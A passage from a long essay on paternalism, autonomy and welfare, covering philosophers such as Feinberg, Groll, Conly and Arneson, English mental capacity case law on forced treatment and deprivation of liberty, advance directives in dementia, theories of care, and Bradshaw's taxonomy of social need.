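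On Feinberg's account, a choice is less than fully voluntary if:

- the person makes it under coercion or duress;
- the person is mistaken about a relevant fact;
- the person's emotional state prevents clear thinking;
- the person reasons badly;
- the person hasn't considered it carefully.

Few choices are fully voluntary, so Feinberg asks only that a choice be voluntary *enough*, and he sets a stricter standard when the possible harm is more serious and harder to reverse. An angry man should be free to shave his head, but a surgeon should refuse to sterilize him until he has calmed down.

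This partly brings back judgments about good choices, because somebody has to judge how bad an outcome would be before setting the bar. Begon asks whether cosmetic surgery counts as a harm. The worse a surgeon thinks it would be for the man who refuses a new hip to give up his allotment, the more questions the surgeon may ask him.

The requirement that people know the facts can justify even more interference. In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly (2013) observes that many motorcyclists who ride without helmets know it is dangerous, and that supporters of helmet laws reply that these riders don't really *appreciate* the danger. If the only evidence for this is that a rider won't wear a helmet, the supporters are calling his choice involuntary because they have already judged it to be a bad one.

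Feinberg himself did not do this. Arneson imagines a young man who decides to kill himself over a disappointment, perhaps because someone else has adopted the pet rabbit he wanted. The man isn't ill or deceived, and he knows he would get over it. Feinberg's rule gives him a right to go ahead. Arneson finds this badly wrong, though he credits Feinberg with not pretending that such a choice could never be voluntary. In a real case, we would have every reason to doubt this description of the man's state of mind, and a soft paternalist could step in at once to find out, but Arneson stipulates that there is no such doubt. Feinberg's rule therefore doesn't turn into a rule about good choices, but only because he would apply it where most people would not.

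One safeguard is to make the outsider name the defect without mentioning the choice. Fernández Núñez (2025), in *Paternalistic Interventions*, similarly thinks that an intervention must respond to a specific flaw in the person's deliberation, and that calling people in general "vulnerable" would allow far too much interference. "He is drunk" and "he thinks the bridge is sound" would qualify, but "he must be confused, or he would agree with me" would not.

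### Bob and the feeding tube

A doctor can do what her patient wishes and still fail to respect his right to decide. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) describes Bob, who is in hospital after a stroke and won't get enough nutrition to survive without a feeding tube. The surgery carries minimal risks and substantial benefits. Bob understands all this but refuses because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. He needs the tube by almost any standard, but he is competent to turn it down.

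If the doctor operated anyway, that would be familiar paternalism. But suppose she adds up everything that bears on Bob's good. The tube would keep him alive, but unwanted surgery would distress him, and running his own life is part of his good. She gives his wishes enough weight to outweigh the benefit of the tube, and tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob might well reply that it was not her decision to make.

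A doctor who respects Bob's authority takes his refusal to settle the matter, whatever she thinks would be good for him. Groll says that she treats Bob's will as *structurally decisive*. A doctor who instead weighs Bob's will against the other considerations about his good, and finds that it outweighs them, treats it as *substantially decisive*.

Both doctors do what Bob wants because he wants it. But if the surgery became a little safer, or Bob a little less upset at the prospect, the first doctor might decide that the benefits now outweighed the harms and operate, while the second would tell Bob the news and ask him again.

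Groll compares Bob's refusal to an order, which is supposed to replace the listener's own view of what would be best. You can have a reason to comply with a demand even if you know it will do no good, because the person was entitled to make it. Authority about facts works differently, since an expert's assertion gives you no reason to believe a claim you know is false. The doctor's superior knowledge would therefore matter if Bob had made a prediction, but it doesn't entitle her to override his instruction.

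The doctor may still try to change Bob's mind. He can forbid the surgery but can't necessarily demand it, because she might have reasons for refusing to operate that have nothing to do with his good. A patient who can't understand the decision isn't in a position to give such an instruction, so whoever decides for him can only weigh his wishes as part of his good.

Groll concludes that people can act paternalistically without going against anyone's will, if they act for a person's good without treating that person's will as decisive. In another of his examples, Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. Ernest has never considered that anyone might do this, so she isn't defying any wish of his, but he would be very upset to find out.

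By this definition some paternalism seems harmless, and Groll compares two employers to find out why. Eleanor bans trans fats from the staff cafeteria purely for her employees' good, although they all opposed the ban. Zella introduces the same ban because her employees asked for it and persuaded her it would be good for them, but she doesn't think she needs their permission. Neither woman treats her employees' will as settling the matter, yet only Eleanor seems to have done wrong. Groll suggests this is because she acts partly on the belief that people capable of sound judgment will fail to use it.

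This explanation works better for cafeterias than for surgery. Suppose Bob's doctor comes to agree with him about the risks and decides for that reason not to operate. She no longer distrusts his judgment, but Bob could still complain that the decision was his to make. Groll concedes that his account is less intuitive when a person clearly has the right to choose. He also leaves open the hard question of why it would be wrong to intervene when someone really is about to choose badly. Answering it, he says, would require explaining what is valuable about autonomy.

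### Coercion that serves people's own goals

Conly thinks autonomy isn't valuable enough to justify leaving people to their mistakes. She begins with a man who is about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it's a sports drink. She would grab his arm, even if she had told him what it was and he refused to believe her. Otherwise he would lose something he values far more than the drink.

Conly thinks many ordinary choices are like this. Most people want to be healthy and solvent, but they reason badly in ways that psychologists have documented, and so they smoke, overeat and run up debts. Education doesn't solve the problem. When she wrote, about 20 per cent of American adults smoked despite the warnings and the taxes, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't. She objects to nudges because they manipulate people and still leave them free to smoke. She concludes that governments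 should ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, require people to save more and control how much they can borrow. A limit on borrowing might help someone in Ruth's position more than advice from Daniel would.

She wants laws to serve the goals people already have, not to tell them what to live for. Each law must do more good than harm, counting resentment, punishment and lost privacy as harms. She would stop companies from making cigarettes before she punished anyone for smoking them. She also rejects state matchmaking, because nobody knows enough to predict which couples will be happy, and people would suffer greatly if the state kept them from marrying the person they chose. In Dworkin's terms, she is a hard but weak paternalist. Berlin would at least have approved of her calling the policy coercion.

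Conly also denies that such laws are insulting. She argues that everybody has these weaknesses, so they don't entitle one group to rule another. Nor does she think it disrespectful to judge people's abilities accurately and act on that judgment. Some people may be glad to have fewer decisions to make, and Conly herself would rather not assess every food additive. As for Feinberg's rule, she thinks there is no natural point at which choices stop being involuntary and become voluntary, so we can decide where interference should end only by weighing costs and benefits.

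Enoch's distinction is a good answer to the point about respect. An accurate low opinion of someone's reasoning needn't be disrespectful, but it doesn't by itself entitle us to act on it without asking them. The lack of a natural dividing line is also less damaging than Conly suggests. Noon is different from midnight even though there is no exact minute at which day becomes night. The man with the anti-freeze is wrong about what is in his glass, while a smoker who has read the warnings, watched his father die of lung cancer and still enjoys his cigarettes isn't wrong about anything so simple.

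That smoker is the main difficulty for Conly. He may care more about the pleasure than about the extra years, as the motorcyclist cares more about the wind than about safety. Conly says that people reason so badly that we can't assume their choices always represent their values. That's true, but it doesn't show that this smoker's choice misrepresents his. A ban would help smokers who wish they could stop, but it would take a pleasure away from those who don't. Perhaps it would do enough good to be worth having, but it wouldn't serve the contented smokers' own goals.

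Her argument is most convincing when people would ask for the coercion themselves. In a case Grill discusses, Odysseus told his sailors to tie him to the mast while he listened to the Sirens, and to ignore him if he asked to be freed. Philosophers either don't count the sailors' refusal to untie him as paternalism or treat it as a special case. Ruth could similarly ask Daniel to keep her card until payday. The coercion would serve her goals, but Daniel's authority would come from her request, not from his being right about budgets. Voters can bind themselves in a similar way by supporting a ban on cigarettes, but the people they outvote haven't asked to be bound.

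### Goods that don't depend on what a person wants

Arneson would allow more than Conly does, because he thinks people can be wrong about their goals as well as about how to reach them. He used to identify welfare with getting what one would prefer after careful thought. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) traces how he gave this up, partly because someone damaged badly enough by injustice might endorse her stunted desires even when calm and fully informed. He came to think that things such as love, achievement and autonomy make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. In one of his examples, Samantha has written an excellent poem but thinks it worthless because of a silly theory of art she has never examined. Arneson thinks the poem still makes her life better.

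If he is right, someone who protests that a thing is no good to her may be mistaken. That alone doesn't entitle anybody to force it on her, since Feinberg could say that she has a right to make mistakes. Arneson replies that no such right can be absolute. A seatbelt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every choice are both paternalistic, but the theocracy does vastly more damage to people's control over their lives, and he thinks it fanatical to rule out both no matter what is at stake.

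Arneson tests this on a law that makes walkers wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Feinberg would defend the law on grounds other than paternalism: some walkers haven't thought about the danger, public hospitals bear the cost of injuries, and hunters who shoot someone feel remorse. Arneson imagines a place where every walker knows the danger and carries insurance, and where the hunters take care but feel no remorse after an accident. He still thinks the law is obviously sensible there, because it protects the walkers.

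Arneson's most uncomfortable argument is about fairness. He says that opposition to paternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers". People differ greatly in how well they choose, often because of genes and upbringing, and bad choosers tend to have worse lives. Sensible paternalistic laws could help them a good deal, but would help good choosers little. A society that refuses on principle to pass such laws therefore favours people who are already doing well.

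Even so, Arneson doesn't want the state to run people's lives. Autonomy is on his list of goods, and losing it will sometimes outweigh whatever else a person gains. Laws can't take account of everyone's circumstances, and officials can be corrupt. If the state singled out people who choose badly for special treatment, it would also brand them as inferior.

*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* argues that these limits depend on the very attitudes Arneson has excluded. He defines autonomy as pursuing and achieving goals that one has adopted after reflecting on them critically. Unlike health, autonomy in this sense requires a person to endorse some goals. The article finds a similar problem in his view of suicide. Arneson thinks people have a duty not to throw away a life that is still a precious opportunity, and that the disappointed young man would violate it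 while a dying patient in great pain would not. To tell these cases apart, someone has to judge what continuing to live would mean for each of them, and listing life as a good doesn't settle that.

Arneson can meet most of this criticism. He claims only that a thing can be good for people without their approval, so he can accept that attitudes sometimes matter. His list already includes some kinds of satisfaction, and it can also include living by goals one has adopted. Living by them could be good even for someone who sees no value in it, just as the poem is good for Samantha. And the value of continued life can depend on a patient's circumstances without depending on the patient's opinion of them, in the way that insulin is good for one person and dangerous for another, whatever either of them thinks.

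The reply has a drawback, though, because if autonomy is one good on a list, Arneson has to weigh it against the others every time, as Bob's first doctor did. Arneson might well conclude that Bob shouldn't have the surgery, and Bob could give him the same answer he gave the doctor.

The 2026 article proposes a firmer limit. Under what it calls conditional objectivism, a thing on the list isn't good for someone who would still reject it after sincere reflection, free of ignorance, bad reasoning and psychological distortion. Samantha's poem still counts as good for her, because she rejects it because of a theory she has never examined. But a state that penalized people for living outside a nuclear family couldn't claim to benefit a woman who had thought hard about family life and preferred to live alone. The compromise is attractive, but it has the same weakness as Feinberg's rule. Somebody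 must decide which rejections are free of distortion, and an official who is sure of the list will tend to see distortion in anyone who disagrees with it.

Edmundson (2005), in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, replies on Feinberg's behalf that Arneson plays down the drawbacks of hard paternalism. Arneson's duty not to waste one's life relies on what Edmundson calls an "ideal-regarding" concept of interests, which means, roughly, that it can be in a person's interest to live up to an ideal she doesn't share. Edmundson allows that the drawbacks may be worth accepting, but he thinks Feinberg saw their size as a powerful argument against paternalism.

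The argument about good choosers is harder to dismiss. It strongly supports general safeguards that burden people little, such as seatbelt laws, but it weakens as the intrusion grows. Most people who write the rules will consider themselves good choosers and, like the most patient participants in the Cologne experiment, may not see how many people their restrictions affect. Bad choosers also have as much reason as anyone else to want their refusals respected. A man who has mismanaged his money and diet all his life has as much right as a prudent one to decide whether a surgeon may operate on his hip.

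## Deciding for people who cannot decide for themselves

Bob could refuse his feeding tube because he understood what it was for. Some patients can't understand a decision, or can't remember the facts long enough to make it, so somebody else has to. The law needs one rule for when others may decide for a patient and another for what they should aim at.

### The Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales both rules are in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, and a specialist court, the Court of Protection, hears the disputes. Before taking over a decision, a doctor or carer has to go through these steps:

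1. Assume that the person can make the decision. Anyone who disagrees must show that incapacity is more likely than not.
2. Take all practicable steps to help the person decide.
3. Don't treat a decision as proof of incapacity merely because it is unwise.
4. Ask whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use and weigh it, and communicate a decision. Being unable to do any one of these is enough to fail.
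5. Ask whether the cause is an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works.

The test applies to one decision at one time. *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia* (Arbuthnot, 2025) describes a young woman with severe anorexia who in 2023 was at times able to conduct her own court case, although there was reason to believe she couldn't make decisions about her treatment.

The third step is the safeguard that Feinberg's account of voluntary choice needed, but it is hard to apply to weighing. A surgeon can check whether the man with the worn hip remembers the risks by asking him to repeat them. She may be tempted to judge whether he has weighed them by what he decides, but giving a fact little weight is different from being unable to give it any. Bob thought about the risks of surgery and cared about them more than his doctor did, whereas someone who can't bear to hear the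 risks at all hasn't begun to weigh them.

If the person can't decide, whoever does must act in the person's best interests. The Act never defines these. *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Commentary on Sections*, the official notes, explains that it covers too wide a range of decisions. It gives a checklist instead. The decision maker must:

- consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity;
- involve the person as fully as is reasonably practicable;
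- consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence a decision the person could make;
- consult carers and anyone with legal power to act for the person, where practicable;
- not be motivated by a desire to bring about death, if the treatment would keep the person alive.

The Act therefore gives much more guidance on who may decide and what they must find out than on what makes a decision right. Part of the checklist resembles an informed-desire theory, since it includes what would influence the person if they had capacity. In a leading Supreme Court case, Baroness Hale said that decision makers must look at welfare in the widest sense and also try to put themselves in the patient's place. These two requirements can conflict, and the Act doesn't rank them.

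### The man who refused an amputation

*Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (Jackson, 2015) concerned a 73-year-old man with diabetes and a foot infection that had reached the bone. He would soon die without an amputation, quite possibly within days. The operation might let him live for about three years, though the doctor who gave that figure called it a very approximate guess. Mr B had had a psychotic illness since his twenties and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. He had been refusing the operation for about a year.

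The judge, Peter Jackson, found that Mr B couldn't make this decision. Mr B believed his leg would get better with proper care if he was allowed to use it, and he shut down any conversation about treatment before anyone could go through the options. The hospital wanted to amputate. The Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B, also favoured amputation, but on a very fine balance. An independent psychiatrist leaned the same way in his report but told the court that he did not know what would be best.

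Jackson went to the hospital and talked with Mr B for over an hour. Mr B said that he wasn't afraid of dying, that the angels had told him he was going to heaven, and that he didn't want the operation even if he was going to die. The last remark is important because, although Mr B was wrong about his chances, he had said what he would want if the doctors were right.

Jackson refused to authorize the amputation. Doctors would have had to sedate Mr B to overcome his resistance, and keep him sedated for some time afterwards. He could never have lived on his own again, and would probably have gone into a nursing home, which he didn't want. Recovery would have taken much of the life he had left, and the missing foot would have continually reminded him that nobody had respected his wishes.

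The hospital's barrister argued that these wishes deserved very little weight because they were so closely connected with the illness. Jackson replied that Mr B had held his beliefs for so long that they were part of who he was, and that imagining him without them was like imagining "an unmusical Mozart". Jackson's reply is also a problem for informed-desire theories. Lonnie-Plus is recognizably Lonnie with better information, but a Mr B who had never heard angels might be too different from the real one to advise him.

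*The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions* (Series, 2016) describes Jackson as placing significant weight on what Mr B wanted. The word "weight" fits because, in Groll's terms, Mr B's refusal was substantially but not structurally decisive. If the operation could have returned him to his flat and his collection of clocks and radios, the same refusal might not have been enough. Mental Health Law Online's *Surrey And Sussex Healthcare NHS Trust v Ms AB* (2015) reports another 2015 case, in which the judge permitted doctors to amputate a woman's leg above the knee, using restraint and sedation.

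A ruling from October 2026 also overrode the patient's refusal. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Responding appropriately to the physical health needs* (2026) describes CG, a 59-year-old man with schizophrenia and a large pituitary tumour. He refused eye surgery because he was convinced that he had no tumour and only needed new glasses. The judge, Lucy Theis, authorized the operation and the restraint it would require. She said CG's incapacity should not leave him worse off than anyone else who needed this standard treatment.

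Jackson had also appealed to equality, but reached the opposite result. He said that a disability shouldn't deprive people of the range of reasonable choices open to everyone else, including refusing an amputation. The two men differ mainly in why they refused. Mr B preferred death to the operation, while CG seems to have wanted a cure for his symptoms and to have been wrong about what would cure them, much like Lonnie with his milk.

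### Best interests or will and preferences

The United Nations has a more radical view of equality. Article 12 of its Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities deals with equal recognition before the law. In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this article to mean that states should stop appointing people to make decisions for disabled adults. States should instead provide support, such as someone who explains the options or understands the person's gestures, and let the person decide.

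When significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee holds that others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" and not on the person's best interests. If a woman in a coma had always hated hospitals, her family would ask what she would have wanted, and the benefit of a longer stay wouldn't settle the decision. The committee hasn't softened its position. In 2025 it recommended that North Korea abolish guardianship and all forms of substituted decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

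For Mr B, this standard gives the same result as Jackson's, but more directly. He had said no, repeatedly and clearly, so nobody would have needed to weigh the advantages of a nursing home. The two standards give different results for CG. He had also said no clearly, and if his refusal stands, his tumour goes untreated because of a delusion. A defender of the committee could reply that his deeper will was to be cured and that surgery would best honour it, but the committee offers "best interpretation" for cases in which others can't find out what a person wants, and CG had told them. Reinterpreting a plain refusal as agreement also comes close to the step that Berlin warned against.

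The committee does have a serious complaint about the English test. Suppose a man with no mental illness thinks doctors invent tumours to make money. He is allowed to refuse the same operation for a reason just as false as CG's, and because of the fifth step nobody may operate on him. One can answer that CG's illness prevents him from responding to evidence, while the other man could still change his mind. But that is probably true of only some stubborn people, and the law doesn't require anyone to check whether it is true of him.

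The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, suggested a compromise in a consultation paper that Jackson discusses. Courts would assume that a person's wishes determined their best interests unless there was good reason to think otherwise. Jackson thought this would only start arguments about what counted as a good reason. He may be right, but anyone who wanted to override the person's wishes would at least have to explain why.

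### A patient who wants to live and refuses to be fed

Patricia, the young woman with anorexia, doesn't fit either standard well. When her family went to court in March 2025, she weighed about 19 kilograms, as much as many five-year-olds. She had said repeatedly that she wanted to live, but she refused the calories she needed and described being fed through a nasal tube under restraint as torture.

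In 2023 another judge, Philip Moor, had accepted her refusal and declared that force-feeding her would be against her best interests. She had just raised her intake from 700 to 1,200 calories a day, as she had promised. Moor thought force would cause her enormous distress for a short-term gain, because she would lose the weight again as soon as it stopped. He recognized that she might well die. Two years later her health was worse, and her parents and aunt asked the court to reconsider.

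Arbuthnot lifted the ban in July 2025. She left the treatment to the doctors rather than ordering anyone to feed Patricia by force. She wrote that letting Patricia decide had "laid an impossible burden on her". An expert witness in the earlier case had said that the anorexia controlled part of Patricia's mind and stopped her from doing what she knew was in her own interests.

The expert's view resembles talk of a "real self", except that Patricia herself said she wanted to live. That doesn't mean she would accept being held down and fed to stay alive. She sincerely wanted both to survive and to be left alone, and an instruction to respect her will and preferences doesn't settle which wish should take priority. The best-interests test at least provides a method, which is to compare the probable outcomes of each choice. But two careful judges used it and reached opposite conclusions, partly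 because the first plan had failed.

Whether forced treatment is in a person's best interests depends largely on whether it would work. Mental Health Law Online's *Leeds and York Partnership NHS Foundation Trust v FF* summarizes another 2025 case, in which the court found that treatment for anorexia was in a woman's best interests but that forced feeding was not, because it was highly burdensome and futile as a treatment for her illness.

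In September 2025 a specialist unit admitted Patricia and detained her under a different law, the Mental Health Act 1983. From 1 July 2026 it fed her entirely by tube, twice a day, with restraint and sedatives. She was still willing to eat and drink, and complained that she was being given a false choice between forced feeding and no feeding. The hospital said nothing less than this treatment would work. She asked the Court of Protection to intervene, which raised the question of whether the court had power over this treatment.

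In *Patricia v Cygnet Healthcare Ltd*, the judge (Peel, 2026) explains that the 1983 Act allows the clinician in charge to treat a detained patient's mental disorder without consent, whether or not the patient has capacity. These patients can pass the five-step test and still have no right to refuse that treatment. Bob, who had had a stroke, could refuse his feeding tube. If doctors had instead detained him for anorexia, they could have fed him against his will even if he reasoned just as well.

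The court's role is also contested when doctors want to stop treatment. According to Evangelicals Now's *Court questions* (2026), in August 2026 the Supreme Court was due to decide whether an NHS body must take disputes over stopping treatment to the Court of Protection when doctors consider the treatment clinically inappropriate.

### Contentment as consent

Many people who lack capacity never refuse anything and seem happy living in care homes with locked doors. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling in *Cheshire West*, the law treated them as deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and weren't free to leave, even if they were content. The state then owed them safeguards, including a proper legal procedure and a quick way to challenge the arrangement in court.

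The UK Supreme Court overruled that decision on 2 June 2026 in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. Judges must now consider a person's whole situation, including how normal the home is and what the restrictions are for. People who can't make a legally valid decision about where to live may still give "valid consent" to confinement. They need only be aware enough of their living arrangements to know, and to communicate, whether they are happy with them.

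Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, explain that someone in a secure care home has tacitly consented if they understand the situation and have a realistic opportunity to object but don't. Judges should take account of sedatives that could suppress objections, and shouldn't infer consent when there is serious doubt. An objection will usually point to a deprivation of liberty.

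Like the UN committee's position, the ruling takes seriously the views of people who fail the legal test of capacity. The Supreme Court thought it arbitrary to disregard everyone's views because some people find it difficult to express theirs. Yet three charities that took part in the case called the result "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" (Local Government Lawyer, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*). Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, argues that the ruling may violate Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody shall be detained except by the law of the land.

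Critics understandably worry that, under the ruling, a resident's contentment can remove the outside check on whether a home suits her. Few people would object to counting it only as evidence that the home does. But a resident who has given up asking to go out may seem satisfied, just as the widows near Calcutta reported good health after a famine. The Supreme Court pointed out that people in care have other protections, such as independent reviews and audits. How much the residents have lost depends on how well those work. Ministers expect far fewer authorizations, according to The Care Home Environment's *Deprivation of liberty ruling will cut authorisations ‘significantly’, say ministers*.

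People who protest are in a stronger position. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026), by Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, reports an October case about BW, a woman who was objecting as loudly and often as her condition allowed. The judge held that hers was not a marginal case, and that people like her are the reason the state has to provide safeguards.

### Margo's instructions

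A person's present contentment may also conflict with what she used to want, though in a case from November 2026 the two agreed. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The Court of Protection, medical treatment, and challenges to received wisdom* (2026) describes RFA, a profoundly disabled woman of 60 who can't speak and depends on a feeding tube. She recognizes her husband and daughter, responds to Robbie Williams songs and isn't in pain. The judge doubted that anyone could establish what she would have said about living like this. He warned that remembering someone as a "fighter" is hugely different from knowing that she would be content to depend on carers for everything. But family and art had always mattered to her, and he found, by a fine margin, that she still had enough of both for the feeding to continue.

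The philosopher Ronald Dworkin (no relation to the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) considered a patient whose past and present wishes might conflict. Margo was a real woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease, and a medical student had visited her and written about her. She read mystery novels but skipped around in them at random, painted the same picture again and again, and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin imagines that Margo, while still well, had signed instructions not to treat her for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now gets pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

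Dworkin thinks we should follow the instructions. As Groll summarizes his argument, people have *experiential* interests in enjoying what they do and *critical* interests, which rest on their convictions about what makes a life good. Critical interests take priority, and only a competent person can have them. Margo enjoys her sandwiches, but when she was well she decided how her whole life should go, and she can no longer revise that decision.

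The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser accepts the distinction and agrees that people with advanced dementia may have only experiential interests. She still thinks we may sometimes set the instructions aside if the patient's present life offers a reasonable amount of pleasure and satisfaction. On this view, Margo should have the antibiotics.

Margo's reason for signing matters. She may have expected dementia to be miserable, and healthy people often misjudge how they would feel in circumstances they haven't experienced. In that case her instructions were based on a wrong forecast, and following them wouldn't give her what she wanted. But she may have foreseen becoming this cheerful woman with her unread novel, and hated the thought of ending that way. Then Dresser can't call the instructions a factual mistake. She has to say that a happy patient's interest in staying alive outweighs a competent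 woman's view of her own life, and many people who sign such documents would be dismayed to hear that.

Agnieszka Jaworska, also a philosopher, questions an assumption that Dworkin and Dresser share. She argues that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, which is more than wanting them. Someone who values being kind to the other residents thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, whereas someone who merely wants a sandwich loses nothing if the craving passes. A patient can value something without remembering much of her past or being able to plan her week, and others can help her plan. Jaworska concludes that such patients still have authority over their own wellbeing, so we should often respect their current wishes.

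For Margo, this means finding out whether she values painting or just enjoys it. Her carers could get some idea by watching what she does when a picture goes wrong. If she no longer values anything, Jaworska's argument gives no reason to put her present wishes first, and the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser remains.

The Mental Capacity Act mostly fits Dworkin's view, because it lets adults make binding refusals of future treatment. But a refusal lapses if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. A court would have to decide whether Margo's obvious enjoyment of life is inconsistent with a refusal of antibiotics, or whether only something she did about the treatment itself would count.

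### Does care need the receiver's endorsement?

Most care involves much smaller decisions than Margo's, about baths and bedtimes and who does up the buttons. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues in *Learning from My Daughter* that good care has to be *completed*, which means that the person who receives it must endorse it, explicitly or implicitly. Kittay hopes that this will answer the charge that care is paternalistic, because care imposed on someone who doesn't endorse it would not count as good care.

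Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, objects that endorsement neither reliably separates good care from bad nor effectively protects against paternalistic abuse. An old man may thank his carer every evening because he has learned that complaints lead to rough handling, and his care may then pass a test of endorsement. A woman with dementia may resist each dose of an antibiotic, recover, and never connect her recovery with the medicine, so her care would fail the test even though it helped her.

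Kittay could reply that thanks given out of fear aren't a real endorsement. She would then need a way to tell real endorsement from false, and the carer who frightened him is the last person who should apply it. The reply also doesn't address the case of the woman, whose refusals are genuine.

Engster prefers an objective standard, which he adapts from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Darwall holds, roughly, that something is good for a person if it would be rational for someone who cared about them to want it for them. Engster adds that good carers must be attentive, responsive and respectful. Without those additions, the standard might allow a loving son to lock his mother's front door to keep her safe. An attentive son would notice that she stands at the door every afternoon at four, and might start taking her for a walk.

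Her behaviour at the door is then evidence about what is good for her, but it doesn't determine it. This seems the better way to treat her behaviour, and it means that the woman who fought off the antibiotic may have had good care after all, though her nurse still had a reason to look for a gentler way to give the antibiotic.

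## Needs defined by states, professions and aid agencies

An attentive carer can watch one old woman and reconsider what she needs. A council responsible for thousands of old people has to decide in advance who will count as needing help and then apply that rule to people its officials have never met, so even a careful rule will fit some of them badly.

### Four ways to count the same people

Bradshaw (1972), in *Taxonomy of social need*, noticed that British administrators and researchers were using the word "need" for four different things:

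- *Normative need* is what experts or officials say people need. They set a standard and count whoever falls below it.
- *Felt need* is what people say they need when somebody asks them.
- *Expressed need* is what people actually request, for example by joining a waiting list.
- *Comparative need* is what people have when they go without a service that others with the same characteristics receive.

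Suppose Edith is 84, has arthritis and lives alone. Washing and dressing take her most of the morning and leave her in pain. She hasn't asked anyone for help.

In England, the Care Act 2014 and its regulations set the main normative standard for home care. Edith meets it if she can't achieve at least two outcomes on an official list, such as keeping clean and being properly dressed, and her wellbeing suffers significantly as a result. She probably does, because the regulations count people as unable to do something if it causes them significant pain or takes them much longer than normal. The Health Survey for England's *Social care for older adults* uses a lower threshold, counting anyone who has difficulty with even one listed activity as needing help with it. By that measure, 24 per cent of people aged 65 and over in 2024 had gone a month without help they needed with a basic activity such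 as washing or climbing stairs. That figure includes people who climb stairs slowly and don't want help.

Edith might say that she needs to get out and see people. Researchers interviewed 24 people with care needs for Ipsos MORI's *Unmet Need for Care* (2017). The interviewees seldom complained of lacking help with washing or dressing. They mentioned loneliness or being stuck indoors much more often, and thought these more important. Many took pride in managing alone, and some feared that accepting help too soon would make them dependent on it.

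Edith has no expressed need. According to The King's Fund's *Social care 360*, 868,000 people aged 65 and over made new requests for publicly funded care in England in 2024/25, and she wasn't one of them. The charity Age UK estimates in NatCen's *Unmet Needs, Unplanned Admissions* (2026) that 2 million older people in England don't get the help they need with everyday activities. The two figures don't cover the same people, since some applicants get everything they ask for, but the gap suggests that a council counting only requests will miss many people like Edith.

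She has a comparative need if a neighbour with equally bad arthritis has a carer every morning. Comparing whole areas is harder. THIIS's *New analysis finds that rural England leaves one in four older people* reports that 38.5 per cent of older people who asked English councils for care in 2024/25 didn't receive it, and that in Hertfordshire the figure was 64.5 per cent. Hertfordshire may be strict, or its applicants may have been less disabled. The figures also include people who got only information or advice, as IT Brief UK's *Digital live-in care on rise as councils miss support* (2026) explains, and for some that may have been enough. Bradshaw adds that even a fair comparison doesn't show that the better-supplied area has all the care it needs.

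A need may or may not be normative, felt, expressed or comparative, which gives sixteen combinations, and Bradshaw discusses twelve of them. Edith's need for help with washing is normative and comparative but neither felt nor expressed, the same combination as unwanted visits from a health visitor. Her need for company is felt and perhaps none of the other three. Bradshaw suggested loneliness as an example of a need that social services aren't there to meet. The Care Act's list now includes maintaining family and other personal relationships, so the official view has since changed.

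Bradshaw wanted researchers to count the people in each combination and leave policymakers to say openly which groups they would serve. He defined "real need" as need that it is appropriate to try to meet, so his scheme is mainly a tool for people who already have the authority to decide. It doesn't explain what makes it true that Edith needs help. He equates felt need with want, and expressed need with want turned into action. A normative standard comes closest to an explanation, but he insists that it expresses somebody's value judgment that a condition like Edith's is incompatible with the values of her society.

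Administrators' budgets also affect who gets help. People with assets above £23,250 don't qualify for publicly funded care, and The King's Fund notes that this limit hasn't changed since 2010/11. Had it risen with inflation, it would have reached £35,118 by 2026/27. If Edith has £30,000 in savings, the freeze makes her ineligible without reducing the help she needs with her arthritis.

In survey data covering ten years, Ipsos MORI found no relationship between people's level of unmet need and changes in their quality of life. This should also concern experts who rely on a normative standard. One explanation is that the standard misses much of what matters to people, such as company and independence. Another is that people who struggle with washing come to expect less. The interviews give some support to both.

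### Why people distrust the experts

The social critic Ivan Illich argued in *Disabling Professions* (1977) that professions create the needs they serve. In his view, doctors, teachers and social workers acquire the power to say who is deficient, to prescribe the remedy, and to stop anyone else from supplying it. People then stop trusting their own abilities, or their neighbours', and really do come to depend on professionals.

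The old people who were afraid of accepting help too soon would have understood Illich's argument. But Edith's arthritis would make buttons difficult for her even if social work had never existed. His argument works better for satisfiers than for the needs behind them. A profession can turn a need for help with dressing into a need for a certified person to do the dressing, by discouraging or forbidding the alternatives. Whether this is bad depends on the alternatives, since few people would want an uncertified neighbour to set a broken hip.

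In *The Liberal Mind* (1963), the political theorist Kenneth Minogue argued that calling something a need makes a political demand sound like a fact. People can debate whether to satisfy a desire, but a need seems to require satisfaction. Since there is no obvious limit to what people can call a need, he worried that a state that undertakes to meet needs would have no clear point at which to stop.

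Minogue is right about the rhetoric, as the motorway planners showed. His prediction is less certain, because officials can use a definition of need to refuse people as well as to serve them, by tightening the criteria or by leaving a savings limit unchanged. In England, the share of people aged 65 and over who received publicly funded long-term care fell from 6.0 per cent in 2015/16 to 5.2 per cent in 2024/25.

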